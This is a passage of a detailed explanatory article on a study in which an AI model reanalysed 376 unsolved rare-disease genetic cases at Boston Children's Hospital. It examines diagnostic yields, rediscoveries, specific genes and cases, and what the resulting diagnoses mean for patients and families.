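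The gap between neurodevelopmental conditions (10%) and sudden deaths (1%) is unlikely to be due to chance, because their intervals don't overlap. The gap between neurodevelopmental and neuromuscular cases could easily be chance. Early psychosis has the highest percentage in the table, but it is the least informative figure because one fewer diagnosis would have halved it.

Neurodevelopmental conditions affect how the brain develops and include intellectual disability and autism. Neuromuscular diseases affect the muscles or the nerves that control them. The early psychosis patients had symptoms such as hallucinations or delusions in childhood or adolescence, far earlier than usual.

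OpenAI says that many of the cases had already gone through several commercial or hospital analysis pipelines, and that teams from different specialties had discussed them. It doesn't say whether some groups, such as the neuromuscular cases, had received more attention than others, such as the sudden deaths. Some cases were certainly old. At the OpenAI event, Brownstein mentioned one that she and her colleagues had examined several times. It was roughly number 151 in a series that has now reached about 3,100.

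### How the mix of cases sets the total

Sudden deaths made up 53% of the cases and two of the 18 diagnoses. Excluding sudden deaths, the yield is 16 of 176, or 9.1%, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14%.

The success rate depends on the mix of cases, so neither 4.8% nor 9.1% describes the model in general. If the team had picked 200 neurodevelopmental cases and 100 sudden deaths instead of the reverse, and had done as well within each group, it would have made 27 diagnoses, or 7.2%, with the same model. A hospital can get a better idea of what to expect from the row for patients most like its own, and from the width of that row's interval.

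OpenAI points out that part of the difference between groups comes from how often a single gene is the cause. The workflow was built to look for single-gene causes, which some patients don't have. A severe neurodevelopmental disorder in a child with healthy parents is often caused by a single de novo variant, which trio data are good at revealing. Sudden deaths have more varied causes. Some children die of an inherited heart-rhythm disorder, but others die of an infection or an accident during sleep that left too little evidence for the first investigation to recognise.

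The model probably also had less clinical information in these cases, because a child who seemed healthy until the night of the death has few HPO terms to compare with the known features of each disease gene. Earlier analysis should already have solved the easier cases, so the share of such deaths with a genetic cause could be higher than the 1% yield.

The lower yield for neuromuscular disease is harder to explain this way, because single genes cause a lot of neuromuscular disease. One possible reason is that the team did not systematically look for repeat expansions, or for several other types of variant that are easy to miss in a standard table. In a repeat expansion, a short piece of DNA occurs too many times in a row. Myotonic dystrophy, for example, results from this type of variant.

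Psychosis usually results from many common genetic variants that each add a little risk, together with non-genetic causes. Onset in childhood is unusual, which makes a single genetic cause with a large effect more likely. Two diagnoses in 15 patients fit that idea, but the group is far too small to test it.

### Seven diagnoses that someone had already made

In seven cases, which Jaech and colleagues call rediscoveries, the model pointed to a disease-causing variant that someone outside the center had already found. This can happen when a family seen at one hospital gets a new test at another, the second hospital finds the cause, and nobody tells the first. The case then stays "unsolved" in the first hospital's research record.

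OpenAI says that seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries. In their abstract, however, Jaech and colleagues list rediscoveries as a secondary output, alongside the model's new biological hypotheses, which could mean that the rediscoveries are in addition to the 18.

If the seven are in addition to the 18, the model led to 18 new diagnoses and found the right answer in 25 cases (6.6%). If they are among the 18, only 11 diagnoses were new to everyone (2.9% of the cases, with an interval of 1.5 to 5.2% by the same exact method).

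OpenAI's version is almost certainly right. Its staff worked on the paper, and the other reading would make its model look better, so the company had no incentive to err in this direction. Its version also fits the abstract, which describes the 18 as "new local diagnoses". The word "local" would add little if they were new everywhere. The authors could have counted the same case in both the yield and the tally of rediscoveries.

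So TechBriefly is right about "18 new diagnoses" only in the sense that all 18 were new to the center. Boston Children's Hospital says on its website that the 18 had "previously gone unrecognized", which also overstates how new seven of them were.

OpenAI doesn't say which groups the seven belong to, so anywhere from three to all ten of the neurodevelopmental diagnoses could be new. The yields in the table can't be converted into yields of new diagnoses. The 10% yield for neurodevelopmental cases, for example, may include several diagnoses the families already had.

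A rediscovery changes little for a family that already knows the diagnosis, but it may be more useful as evidence about the model. The team knew the answers to the solved cases and adjusted the prompt until the model did well on them. The rediscoveries were close to a blind test, because the reviewers had no diagnosis in their records and the model still reached the same one as an outside institution.

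It has two weaknesses, though. First, OpenAI says public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in several cases, so the ClinVar grades in the model's table may have revealed the answer, as they could on the solved cases. If so, the model found a label that people at the center had overlooked, which is useful, but it did not independently confirm the diagnosis. Second, nobody knows how many more of the 376 patients have a diagnosis elsewhere that the model missed, so the seven successes can't be used to calculate a success rate.

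A diagnosis can also be new even when the variant is well known. Brownstein said the answer was sometimes a known pathogenic variant in a gene that researchers had not linked to the patient's symptoms when the center first received the case. By the time the model analyzed the case, she said, it was "a no-brainer". If no one had made the connection for that patient, the diagnosis belongs among the 11.

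Few if any of the 18 diagnoses are likely to involve a disease new to science. The study counted a diagnosis only if the variant was classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and it is very hard for a variant to reach either grade without existing evidence that damage to the gene causes disease.

### Which diseases were they?

OpenAI names the genes or the chromosome region in six cases, and only one of them is explicitly among the 18.

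| Gene or region | What it was linked to | Group | Among the 18? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HSPB8* | Myofibrillar myopathy, a disease of progressive muscle weakness | Neuromuscular | Yes |
| *CDK13* | Features that only partly match the gene's known disorder | Neuromuscular | Probably |
| 22q11.2 deletion | DiGeorge syndrome, including psychiatric symptoms | Early psychosis | Probably |
| *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* | A mixture of muscle and neurodevelopmental features | Not stated | Not stated |
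| *TTN* and *SRPK3* | A disease that involves both genes | Not stated | Not stated |
| *S1PR1* | Vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment | Neurodevelopmental | No |

In its account, OpenAI names no gene or disease for at least 13 of the 18 diagnoses, even if every uncertain case in the table counts. It doesn't identify any case in the table as one of the two sudden-death diagnoses. The neurodevelopmental group supplied more than half of the diagnoses, but the only gene OpenAI ties to that group is *S1PR1*, which isn't a diagnosis. The published examples are probably the more striking ones, so they are a poor guide to the typical diagnosis.

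The *HSPB8* patient had a frameshift variant, which adds or removes a number of bases that isn't a multiple of three. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene three bases at a time, so they misread everything after the variant. In myofibrillar myopathy, abnormal protein structures build up inside muscle fibers and weaken them.

OpenAI says that neither the *HSPB8* nor the *CDK13* findings perfectly matched the disorders doctors usually associate with those genes. *CDK13* is known mainly for a syndrome of heart defects, distinctive facial features and intellectual disability, so it is a surprising gene to find in a neuromuscular patient. The team sees a possible phenotype expansion, meaning that damage to the gene may cause a wider range of symptoms than previously reported. But the match could also be poor because the variant is not the whole cause. OpenAI acknowledges that finding out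 will require more patients and laboratory work.

The 22q11.2 deletion is a missing piece of chromosome 22 that usually contains dozens of genes, so this was not strictly a single-gene disease. The deletion wasn't listed in the data the model received, and genome sequencing later confirmed it. The early psychosis group had only two diagnoses, so this case probably accounts for half of that group's 13.3% yield.

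The patient with variants in *LAMA2*, a muscular dystrophy gene, and *FOXP1*, which is linked to intellectual disability and language problems, seems to have had two separate genetic conditions, each explaining some of the symptoms. OpenAI calls the *TTN* and *SRPK3* case digenic, which normally means that variants in the two genes together cause one disease and neither would be enough alone. Each of these two-gene cases would add only one to the total, because the study counted cases rather than genes.

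The clearest example of a result outside the 18 is the model's proposal that a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* could explain one patient's vitiligo. The patient also has a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs. Brownstein said at the event that this proposal isn't one of the diagnoses. Researchers still have to test it in the laboratory.

### Were the patients children?

OpenAI's headline refers to diseases "affecting children", and Boston Children's Hospital describes all 376 cases as pediatric. Most of the illnesses began in childhood, but fewer of the patients were still children when they were diagnosed.

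The patient with the *HSPB8* variant, whom OpenAI identifies by her first name, Kyra, first showed weakness at nine and was diagnosed about a week before she turned 28. Anthony (2026), in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, reports that many of the 18 are now adults. This is expected because the cases built up over 10 to 15 years, and a child who enrolled at eight in 2012 would be about 22 now. OpenAI describes the neuromuscular group as "people" rather than children.

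Two of the 18 diagnoses came from the SUDP group, so they explain children's deaths that previously had no known cause. That means at most 16 diagnoses went to living patients, including at least one adult.

Anthony also writes that the researchers ran the data of 18 patients through the model, but does not mention the other 358 patients. A reader could easily conclude that the model had solved every case it was given.

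### Where "more than 40" fits in

The larger figure in OpenAI's customer story about the hospital is less clear, because the story uses it in one place for the number of diagnoses and in another for the number of rare conditions diagnosed. The two counts can differ, since two patients with the same disease are two diagnoses but one condition.

The 18 are most likely part of the 40. The study covered 376 of the center's thousands of cases, so staff may well have used the tool on other patients too. At the study's overall yield, 40 diagnoses would require about 830 cases, which is plausible for a center of this size. The 40 could also include strong candidates that had not met the study's definition of a diagnosis, or results from other AI tools at the hospital.

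OpenAI hasn't said which of these is right. Its account of the study doesn't include the "more than 40" figure, and the customer story doesn't include the 18 or the 376. The customer story also doesn't give the number of cases examined, which is needed to calculate a yield, or the number of its more than 40 diagnoses that were rediscoveries.

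## How did the model reach answers that earlier reviews had missed?

Some answers had become easy to find by the time the model was used. In the "no-brainer" cases that Brownstein described at the OpenAI event, other groups had linked the gene to the patient's symptoms after the case first came in, and the model could find their work.

New links between genes and diseases build up quickly. OMIM, a standard catalogue of human genes and genetic diseases, adds about 200 entries a year, according to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*. A case last read ten years ago predates roughly 2,000 of them. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination* describes a patient with severe developmental problems and a wasting cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The researchers analyzed the patient's data in 2020 without finding the cause. In May 2021 OMIM added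 an entry for a disease of the gene *GEMIN5*, and when the researchers rechecked the data, they found a variant in each of the patient's two copies of the gene.

That team made 33 new diagnoses when it reviewed the cases of 553 patients again, but only eight depended on new OMIM entries. The other 25 came from variants that the earlier data processing had missed. OpenAI hasn't published a similar breakdown for the 18 Boston diagnoses, so it isn't clear how many couldn't have been made earlier and how many were overlooked.

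The task is fairly easy when the variant already has a pathogenic grade. Searching the table for the word "pathogenic" would find the right row, along with some irrelevant ones, because many healthy people carry one damaged copy of a gene for a recessive disease. The model still has to check that the symptoms and the inheritance fit. A geneticist could do the same in a few minutes, but only after someone has decided to reopen the case.

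### A deletion that wasn't in the table

In one of the early psychosis cases, the child was missing part of one copy of chromosome 22. This 22q11.2 deletion was harder to find because the table had no row for it, but OpenAI says the table did contain a run of low-quality calls on that chromosome. A call is the software's decision about which version of the DNA a person has at a given position.

A deletion can produce poor calls because it leaves less DNA to read. Take a position inside the missing piece where the child's one remaining copy has a variant. Every read will show the variant. The software normally assumes that there are two copies, so it has to choose between two explanations: either both copies have the variant, or only one does and all the reads happened to come from that one. With 30 reads, the chance of such a coincidence is about one in a billion, and the software can confidently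 report that both copies have the variant. (It would be wrong, since there is only one copy.)

Suppose the position is in a poorly covered part of the genome, where a person with two copies would have ten reads. The child has about five, and the chance that five reads all come from one of two copies is one in 32, so the software marks the call as doubtful. One doubtful call is weak evidence of a deletion, but the deletion affects every position inside it, so there may be many doubtful calls in a row.

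The parents' data can provide another clue. If the father has only the base A at some position and the mother has only G, their child should have one of each. A child who lacks the mother's copy will show only A. Jaech and colleagues mention patterns in the quality of the calls but don't say whether the model also used this kind of mismatch.

Runs of poor calls are common, and most have nothing to do with disease. Some stretches of DNA are hard to sequence, and others are so repetitive that software can't determine where a read belongs. The 22q11.2 region has blocks of nearly identical DNA on either side, which make reads there hard to place. These blocks are also why this deletion keeps occurring, because they can line up wrongly when the body makes eggs or sperm. An analyst who sees poor calls in this area could therefore reasonably ignore them. The study's prompt included a warning not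 to trust variants with few reads, which was good advice for each variant taken separately, but the run as a whole was a sign of the deletion.

The model connected the run with the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric features and proposed DiGeorge syndrome, the disorder caused by a 22q11.2 deletion. This deletion can cause all of these findings. It removes genes that the embryo needs to form the thymus, where some immune cells mature, and the large arteries leaving the heart. It also affects the brain, so learning difficulties are common, and roughly a quarter of adults with the deletion develop schizophrenia or a similar illness. Heart defects, psychosis and poor sequencing data each have many other causes, but few explain all of them in one child.

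Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. Genome sequencing covers DNA much more evenly than exome sequencing, so a deletion shows up as a long stretch with about half the usual number of reads. The typical 22q11.2 deletion is about 3 million bases long, which is hard to mistake for noise. The follow-up tested the model's idea, since the new data could instead have shown two normal copies.

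The catch was clever, but it's slightly odd that it was needed, because this is one of the best-known deletions in medicine. A chromosomal microarray, a routine test for missing or extra DNA, normally detects it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the child ever had that test. Specialised software can also look for missing pieces in old exome data, and Demidov, Yaldiz and colleagues (2024) report new diagnoses from doing this in *Comprehensive reanalysis for CNVs in ES data from unsolved rare disease cases*. The Boston team didn't search systematically for deletions in the 376 cases, so nobody knows how many others the model missed or how often it suggested one that wasn't there.

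The case is probably among the 18, because a confirmed deletion that matches the child's illness would be a strange thing to leave out.

### Two genes in one patient

The researchers prompted the model to find a single-gene cause, but it sometimes proposed two genes when they explained a complicated case better. The patient with *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* variants seems to have two separate diseases (a dual diagnosis), while the patient with *TTN* and *SRPK3* variants has one disease caused by the two genes together (a digenic disease).

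The difference matters to relatives. A brother who inherits only one of the two variants can expect to stay healthy if the disease is digenic, but he could be affected if each variant causes its own dominant disease.

*LAMA2* muscular dystrophy is recessive, while one damaged copy of *FOXP1* is enough to cause disease. A complete dual diagnosis would therefore normally need three variants, two of them in *LAMA2*, but OpenAI doesn't list the variants. If the patient has only one in *LAMA2*, they may just be a carrier, and the muscle problems would need another explanation.

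Geneticists fairly often see patients with two rare diseases at once. *Methods to Improve Molecular Diagnosis in Genomic Cold Cases in Pediatric Neurology* estimates that about 4% of the cases solved by exome sequencing have more than one diagnosis. In *Challenging Occam's Razor*, Spedicati, Morgan and colleagues (2022) found seven such patients among 342 with complex symptoms. Each disease caused distinct problems in five of them, but the symptoms overlapped in the other two, which makes a second disease easier to miss. At a rate of 4%, a group of 18 diagnosed patients would include, on average, about one with more than one diagnosis.

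Allowing a diagnosis to involve two genes also makes it easier to be wrong. If 500 genes remain in a patient's table after filtering, they form almost 125,000 pairs, and a few of those will match a complicated set of symptoms by chance. A simple safeguard for a dual diagnosis is to require strong evidence for each variant separately.

That safeguard doesn't work for a digenic disease, where neither variant is enough alone, so the evidence has to come from people who have both. *Digenic inheritance involving a muscle-specific protein kinase and the giant titin protein*, published in 2024, found that damaging *SRPK3* variants led to a progressive muscle disease only in people who also had a variant in one copy of *TTN*. *SRPK3* is on the X chromosome, and males have only one X, so a single variant can leave them without a working copy. The researchers found the combination in none of the 76,702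 healthy males they checked. They also bred zebrafish with equivalent damage in both genes, and the fish developed muscle disease.

OpenAI calls the digenic explanation "previously unrecognized", presumably meaning in this patient, because the 2024 paper had already described the combination. Before that paper, a careful analyst would have had good reason to dismiss both variants. *TTN* encodes titin, the largest known human protein, and is so long that many healthy people have a rare variant in it. *SRPK3* was not an established muscle disease gene. The model may have needed only to find the 2024 paper and notice that the patient had both variants, which would take less reasoning than working out the two-gene explanation independently.

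The *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* case could have counted towards the 18 in the usual way. It is harder to guess whether the digenic case counted, because the ACMG/AMP criteria mainly cover variants that cause disease on their own.

### When the patient doesn't quite fit the gene

Kyra's *HSPB8* diagnosis is one of the 18. The protein made by *HSPB8* helps clear damaged components from muscle cells, according to *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders*. In patients with this kind of myofibrillar myopathy, clumps of several proteins build up in the muscle fibers.

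Geneticists first linked *HSPB8* to inherited nerve disease. *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* dates the first description of the muscle disease to 2016, in two families. Kyra was about 18 by then and had been weak since she was nine, so for roughly the first half of her search no doctor could have made this diagnosis. The disease is still extremely rare, with 60 published cases according to Anthony, who cites the charity CureMFM13.

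The effect of a frameshift depends partly on where it falls. Two of the variants that earlier researchers found in *HSPB8* patients are close to the end of the gene. In one, the cell starts misreading at amino acid 170 of a protein that normally has 196. It also misreads the normal stop signal, so it would produce a protein of 213 amino acids. OpenAI doesn't say exactly where Kyra's variant is.

Researchers disagree about how these frameshifts cause disease. They may leave muscles with too little HSPB8 protein. *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders* reports that patients with the two variants had 40 to 60% less of it in their muscles and no sign of the overlong version. But mice with no HSPB8 at all don't develop the muscle or nerve disease, which suggests that at least some *HSPB8* variants produce a toxic protein. The answer will affect treatment, because supplying more of the normal protein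 might fix a shortage, but researchers would want to stop cells from making a toxic one.

Phenotype expansions, which OpenAI suspects for both *HSPB8* and *CDK13*, are common in rare diseases. As *Lessons learned from the search for genes responsible for rare Mendelian disorders* points out, researchers have often seen only a few patients with a given disease, so they underestimate how much it varies.

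For *HSPB8*, other patients already support a wider range of disease. *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* describes a muscle disease that usually begins between adolescence and middle age, though the youngest reported patient was six. *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy* describes three more patients, each with a different frameshift, who had early-onset disease with severe breathing problems and possibly heart problems. Kyra, who was on a ventilator by 13, looks much less unusual beside these three than beside the patients in older reports, which mostly described nerve disease or weakness that began in adulthood.

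The *CDK13* case is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't describe the patient's symptoms. Low muscle tone is a recognized feature of the *CDK13* syndrome, so the mismatch could be small, but it could also be a sign of a second disease. *Methods to Improve Molecular Diagnosis in Genomic Cold Cases in Pediatric Neurology* describes a study of 108 patients with neurodevelopmental conditions. In 19 families, doctors thought a known disease was showing unusual features, and six of those families turned out to have more than one diagnosis. At that rate, it would be worth searching the *CDK13* patient's genome again for a muscle disease gene. Finding other people with similar *CDK13* variants and the same muscle problems would be better evidence that *CDK13* is responsible for all of the patient's symptoms.

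### A hypothesis about vitiligo

The model's proposal about *S1PR1* goes further beyond existing knowledge than any of these cases. *S1PR1* is the gene for a receptor, a cell-surface protein that responds to the signaling molecule sphingosine-1-phosphate (S1P). The patient has vitiligo and a deletion that removes 11 amino acids from the receptor. The deletion is 33 bases long, a multiple of three, so the cell reads the rest of the gene normally and makes a receptor with a piece missing. It is hard to tell from the sequence alone how well such a receptor works.

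In vitiligo, the immune system attacks the skin's pigment cells. The model suggested that the deletion changes the receptor's signaling in a way that reduces pigment production and helps immune cells stay in the skin. Known biology gives some support to the idea about immune cells. T cells, which do much of the damage in vitiligo, use this receptor to follow S1P out of tissues, and those that settle in the skin long-term make less of the receptor. A weakened receptor might therefore leave T cells in the skin too long.

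But T cells also need the receptor to leave the lymph nodes. Fingolimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, works largely by disabling the receptor, which traps the cells there. So if the receptor were weak throughout the body, fewer T cells might reach the skin. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention this problem or specify whether the deletion makes the signal weaker or stronger.

Brownstein said the model's search turned up a paper from about 2000 which argued that *S1PR1* should be seriously considered as a cause of vitiligo. Researchers then usually called the gene *EDG1*, so someone searching only for its current name could easily have missed the paper. The model combined that earlier idea with later work on the pathway and with the deletion in this patient. Brownstein rejected the link at first but accepted it after reading the papers. She thinks she or another motivated researcher could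 have made the connection with unlimited time.

Spichak reported in late August 2026 that research was under way into whether the variant causes the patient's vitiligo. Brownstein hopes it could eventually lead to a new treatment.

For now, the main alternative explanation is coincidence. Vitiligo affects about one person in 100 to 200, so two to four of the 376 patients might have it whatever their genes, and everyone has some rare variants. The patient's heart defect, in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are swapped, could also be related, because mice need this receptor to form normal blood vessels, but the published hypothesis covers only the vitiligo.

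Researchers could start by checking whether the patient's parents have the deletion. If a parent has it and has healthy skin, the hypothesis is weaker but still possible, because a variant can raise the risk of a disease without always causing it. If the deletion is de novo, the hypothesis is somewhat stronger. Researchers can also put the deletion into cells and measure whether the receptor still reaches the surface and responds to S1P, whether pigment cells make less pigment, and whether T cells move differently. Even if the results support the hypothesis, they would still need to find unrelated people with vitiligo and damaging *S1PR1* variants, and show that such variants are rarer in people without the disease. The *S1PR1* hypothesis is so far based on one patient, whereas the researchers who linked *TTN* and *SRPK3* had patients with variants in both genes, tens of thousands of healthy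 people for comparison, and an animal model.

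## What does a diagnosis change for the patient and the family?

The researchers did not measure whether the 18 diagnoses changed anyone's care, according to OpenAI's list of the study's limitations. Patients' accounts give some idea of how much a diagnosis matters to them, and larger studies have counted the actions doctors took after a genetic result.

### Kyra's answer after 19 years

When Kyra was nine, her mother noticed in karate class that Kyra's stances weren't as deep as before. She had also become slower at soccer, and she walked and ran on her toes. Her pediatrician couldn't explain the weakness and sent her to a specialist. By 13 she used a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator, though OpenAI reports that her condition has since plateaued.

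About a week before her 28th birthday, one patient learned that she has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, which has no cure. "I just didn't expect to get an answer in my lifetime," she told Anthony. She said it was "nice to have a name" and that the diagnosis had given her and her family clarity, closure and a connection to other people with the disease.

Kyra can't learn much about her future from the diagnosis, because researchers have published only about 60 cases and the patients vary a lot. Institut de Myologie's *A mutation in HSPB8 leads to axial and proximal myofibrillar myopathy* (2025) describes a patient whose legs began to weaken at about six. At 18 she had a stiff, curved spine, and her vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath, was 62% of normal. Kyra's symptoms began at about nine, yet she needed a ventilator by 13. Both patients have a frameshift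 variant in *HSPB8*, so knowing the gene and the type of variant is not enough to predict how fast the disease will progress.

Connecting with other patients can also help drug research. The charity Cure MFM13 promotes a global patient registry and wants to speed up drug development, according to Rare Revolution Magazine. The Muscular Dystrophy Association (MDA) encourages people with *HSPB8* variants to join the registry. Someone who has been told only that they have "muscle weakness of unknown cause" would have no reason to sign up. Companies need patients to test drugs, and with so few known cases, each new diagnosis makes a trial slightly more feasible.

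Kyra thinks AI can be "a very useful tool" for researchers working on cases as complicated as hers, but she said "we do have to be very cautious". She said people who get life-changing health news want human contact and want to feel that others care and listen.

### What Stav Rones could do with a diagnosis

Stav Rones, a software engineer who takes part in research at the Manton Center, spoke at the OpenAI event about his own diagnosis. Nobody there said he was one of the study's patients, so his story is about the value of a diagnosis, not the model.

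Rones grew up in the Boston area, where he rowed and played baseball and basketball. As a teenager he began to have pain and trouble with certain movements. He was misdiagnosed once, and it took at least three or four years to work out that the problem was neurological and at least five more to work out that it was genetic.

One benefit he mentioned was avoiding harm, since people who don't know what they have may do things that make it worse. He gave no example, but epilepsy offers a clear one. Dumitra, Streață and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnostic Yield and Clinical Actionability of Genetic Testing in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* that doctors avoid sodium-channel blockers, a common type of seizure medicine, in some patients with variants in the gene *SCN1A*. Without a genetic test, a doctor could easily prescribe one to such a patient.

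Rones also valued meeting other people with the disease, and said family planning was one of the biggest benefits for him. Beggs said Rones can now contact a company that is developing a drug for his specific condition. Most patients with neuromuscular disease can't do that. They receive largely supportive care, such as surgery to straighten a curved spine, and Beggs said a diagnosis leads to a specific therapy for only "a small subset" of patients today.

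### Relatives and future children

For family planning, the most useful parts of a diagnosis are the exact variant and the way the disease is inherited. If a child has a recessive disease because both parents are carriers, each later sibling has a one-in-four chance of having it too. The patient's own children will usually be healthy carriers. If the child instead has a dominant disease caused by a de novo variant, the parents are unlikely to have another affected child, but each of the patient's own children has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant.

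The MDA describes Kyra's disease as dominant. Before her diagnosis, a genetic counselor could not have told her which of these risks applied, because muscle weakness can be inherited either way.

Once a laboratory knows the variant, it can test relatives, a pregnancy, or embryos created by in vitro fertilization. *A genomic strategy for precision medicine in rare diseases* reports on a Spanish programme whose results led to 5,113 follow-up tests. Most were for living relatives, including 1,526 tests of people who had no symptoms yet and 1,312 tests for carriers. Only 30 were prenatal diagnoses. The programme also recommended 101 embryo tests.

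This benefit shrinks with time. When a diagnosis comes after 20 years, the parents have usually finished having children, although the patient and any siblings may be about to start.

A child's diagnosis can reveal that a parent needs care too. *Diagnostic Yield of Comprehensive Reanalysis After Nondiagnostic Short-Read Genome Sequencing in Infants* describes nine diagnoses made by reanalysing the genomes of infants with epilepsy. One boy had spinocerebellar ataxia type 2, an inherited disease that affects movement. His parent was found to have it too and needed immediate medical attention. The diagnosis gave doctors more information about the likely course of the disease in eight of the nine cases, but influenced treatment in only one.

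A child's genome can also reveal a health risk unrelated to the child's illness. Beggs recalled telling a mother that her sick child had inherited a breast cancer risk variant from her. The mother's sister, mother and aunt had all had breast cancer, and the family hadn't known that the cause was genetic.

A genetic diagnosis can relieve guilt or make it worse. In *Participant experiences of genome sequencing for rare diseases*, an interview study of people from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, one parent had feared that her lifestyle during pregnancy had caused her child's condition, and the diagnosis eased her guilt. But a mother in *Parents’ Perspectives on the Utility of Genomic Sequencing* found it hard to look at her son after his result, "because you find out what happened to him, because of you". The inheritance pattern probably matters, because an inherited variant may give parents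 a new reason for blame, however unfair, while a de novo variant gives neither parent a reason to feel that they passed the disease on. This is a good reason to have a genetic counselor explain the result.

### After a child's sudden death

Two of the study's diagnoses were in SUDP cases, where the child had already died, so any benefit is to the family. Parents often blame themselves after such a death, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *Sudden, unexplained child deaths often have a genetic cause*. The hospital's researchers examined 352 children who had died suddenly, most before their first birthday. In 37 cases (11%), they found variants that had probably played a role, many of them in genes linked to heart disease, epilepsy or metabolic disorders. The "often" in the title is therefore a bit strong. The process sometimes also lets counselors reassure parents that their child most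 likely died peacefully.

Parents will also want to know whether their other children are at risk. *De novo mutations in childhood cases of sudden unexplained death* analysed the DNA of 124 children and their parents, and found that variants contributed to 9% of the deaths. Most of the harmful variants were de novo, meaning they were not detected in either parent, which is fairly reassuring for brothers and sisters. Their risk isn't zero, because a parent can carry a variant in some eggs or sperm even when a blood test doesn't show it.

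Other causes put siblings at much higher risk. *Genetic evaluation of sudden unexpected death in infants and children* (Pries, van der Crabben and colleagues, 2025) includes a baby who died of low blood sugar caused by HMG-CoA lyase deficiency, a recessive disease in which the body can't properly use certain fats and proteins for energy. Each brother or sister has a one-in-four chance of having the same disease. Avoiding long periods without food can often prevent dangerous drops in blood sugar in an affected child, so this diagnosis could save a sibling's life.

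If the variant is in a heart gene, relatives may need a genetic test, an electrocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart and sometimes an exercise test or MRI scan, as *Beyond Conventional Autopsy* explains. Those who have the disease can take medicine, avoid strenuous exercise or, if the risk is high, have a defibrillator implanted. *Postmortem genetic testing in sudden death* cites research that found disease in 25 to 47% of relatives screened after a sudden death. The rates are probably lower for relatives of infants who die, since inherited heart disease explains only a minority of infant deaths.

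Pries and colleagues studied 102 Dutch cases in which a child had died suddenly and doctors had ordered genetic tests. A variant helped explain the death in 13 of them, but doctors recommended heart or genetic screening of relatives in 54. Many families therefore go through screening without a genetic explanation for the death. Privacy rules kept the researchers from seeing the relatives' results, so they couldn't say how many had a treatable disease.

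A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. In one of the Dutch cases, doctors at first accepted a variant of uncertain significance as part of the explanation, but later evidence made that unlikely. A family given such an explanation might have healthy relatives tested for a harmless variant while the real cause goes unnoticed. The Boston study counted only pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants, which makes such mistakes less likely.

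OpenAI doesn't name the genes in the two SUDP cases, so it isn't clear whether any relatives needed tests or treatment. The other 198 cases in that group still had no confirmed answer. Richard Goldstein, who directs the hospital's programme for these families, thinks a thorough search is still worth something to them, because "we can tell families that we've looked as hard as possible".

### How often does a diagnosis change care?

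Estimates range from about 14% to 88% of diagnosed patients, mainly because researchers count different things.

In *Population-scale genomic medicine with the Hong Kong Genome Project*, Ying, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report diagnoses for 553 of 2,227 patients with suspected genetic disease, after an average wait of 13 years. They identified potential changes in care for 488 of the 553 (88.2%), one of the highest figures for this outcome. The most common change was closer monitoring for complications (81.7%), followed by guidance on which medicines to use or avoid (47.2%). The entry criteria for a clinical trial were met by 17.5%, although two conditions, a form of hearing loss and neurofibromatosis, accounted for about half of those patients.

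These were changes a diagnosis could lead to, whether or not they happened. In *Clinical implementation of a multidisciplinary pipeline for genome sequencing in rare diseases*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2025) counted what doctors in South Korea actually did. Of 150 families with a genetic finding, 56 (37.3%) had some intervention. In 29 families this was monitoring, in 15 a specific medicine, and in 11 a transplant or other surgery. Some of the 150 had only inconclusive results, so the share may be higher among patients with a firm diagnosis. But someone whose kidneys are failing needs a transplant whether or not anyone has found the gene, so not every intervention can be attributed to the diagnosis.

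The wider literature has the same problem. Dumitra and colleagues combined 16 studies of neurodevelopmental conditions and found that 58% of diagnosed patients had at least one change in management that doctors attributed to the result. None of the studies had an untested comparison group. In one, doctors also changed the management of 67% of patients whose variants were benign, presumably because patients who see a specialist often get a new referral or test anyway. Leaving out that study and others with unusual methods barely changed the average, but the remaining studies also lacked a comparison group. Dumitra and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and stress that a change in management doesn't prove that the patient got better.

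The strictest estimate is the most relevant to the Boston study because it, too, comes from reanalysis of unsolved cases. Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses*, counted only approved medicines and preventive interventions, not reproductive choices or the monitoring of relatives. Of 506 newly diagnosed patients, 73 (14.4%) had a variant in a gene for which such an option might exist. Treatment doesn't always work, though. Two young adults in the project with the same variant in a muscle gene received the same medicines. One improved by 50% on measures of muscle fatigue, while the other was no better after three months.

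*Implementation of a medical genomics program for rare diseases in Uruguay* reports similar results. A diagnosis pointed to a specific treatment for only 1% of 92 patients but provided a reason for genetic counseling in 52%.

About 16 of the 18 patients diagnosed in the Boston study are living. At the European rate, about two of them would have a disease linked to a gene for which there is a medicine or preventive option. This is a rough guess, since the Boston patients may have quite different diseases. Some of the 16 may also have already been diagnosed at another institution.

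The child with the 22q11.2 deletion may be among those whose care changed most. Dumitra and colleagues found that a positive result from a chromosomal microarray, which can detect such deletions, led to action in 66% of patients, compared with 40% for exome sequencing. They suggest that established guidelines for the syndromes that microarrays detect may partly explain the difference. For example, doctors who know that a child has this deletion check the child's blood calcium, because low calcium can cause seizures and is easy to treat.

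## Would ordinary reanalysis or existing software have found the same answers?

The Boston study can't show whether ordinary reanalysis or existing software would have found the same answers, because it had no comparison group. The researchers ran all 376 cases through the model, and no second team reviewed them at the same time without it. They could only compare the results with specialists' earlier evaluations of these patients, which had not produced a diagnosis.

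Comparing the model's results with the team's earlier reviews is unfair because the model wasn't the only thing that had changed. The team had last opened many of the files years earlier. A good analyst who reopened them when the model ran, with up-to-date ClinVar and PubMed data and a few free months, would surely have solved some of them too.

### Three explanations for the gain

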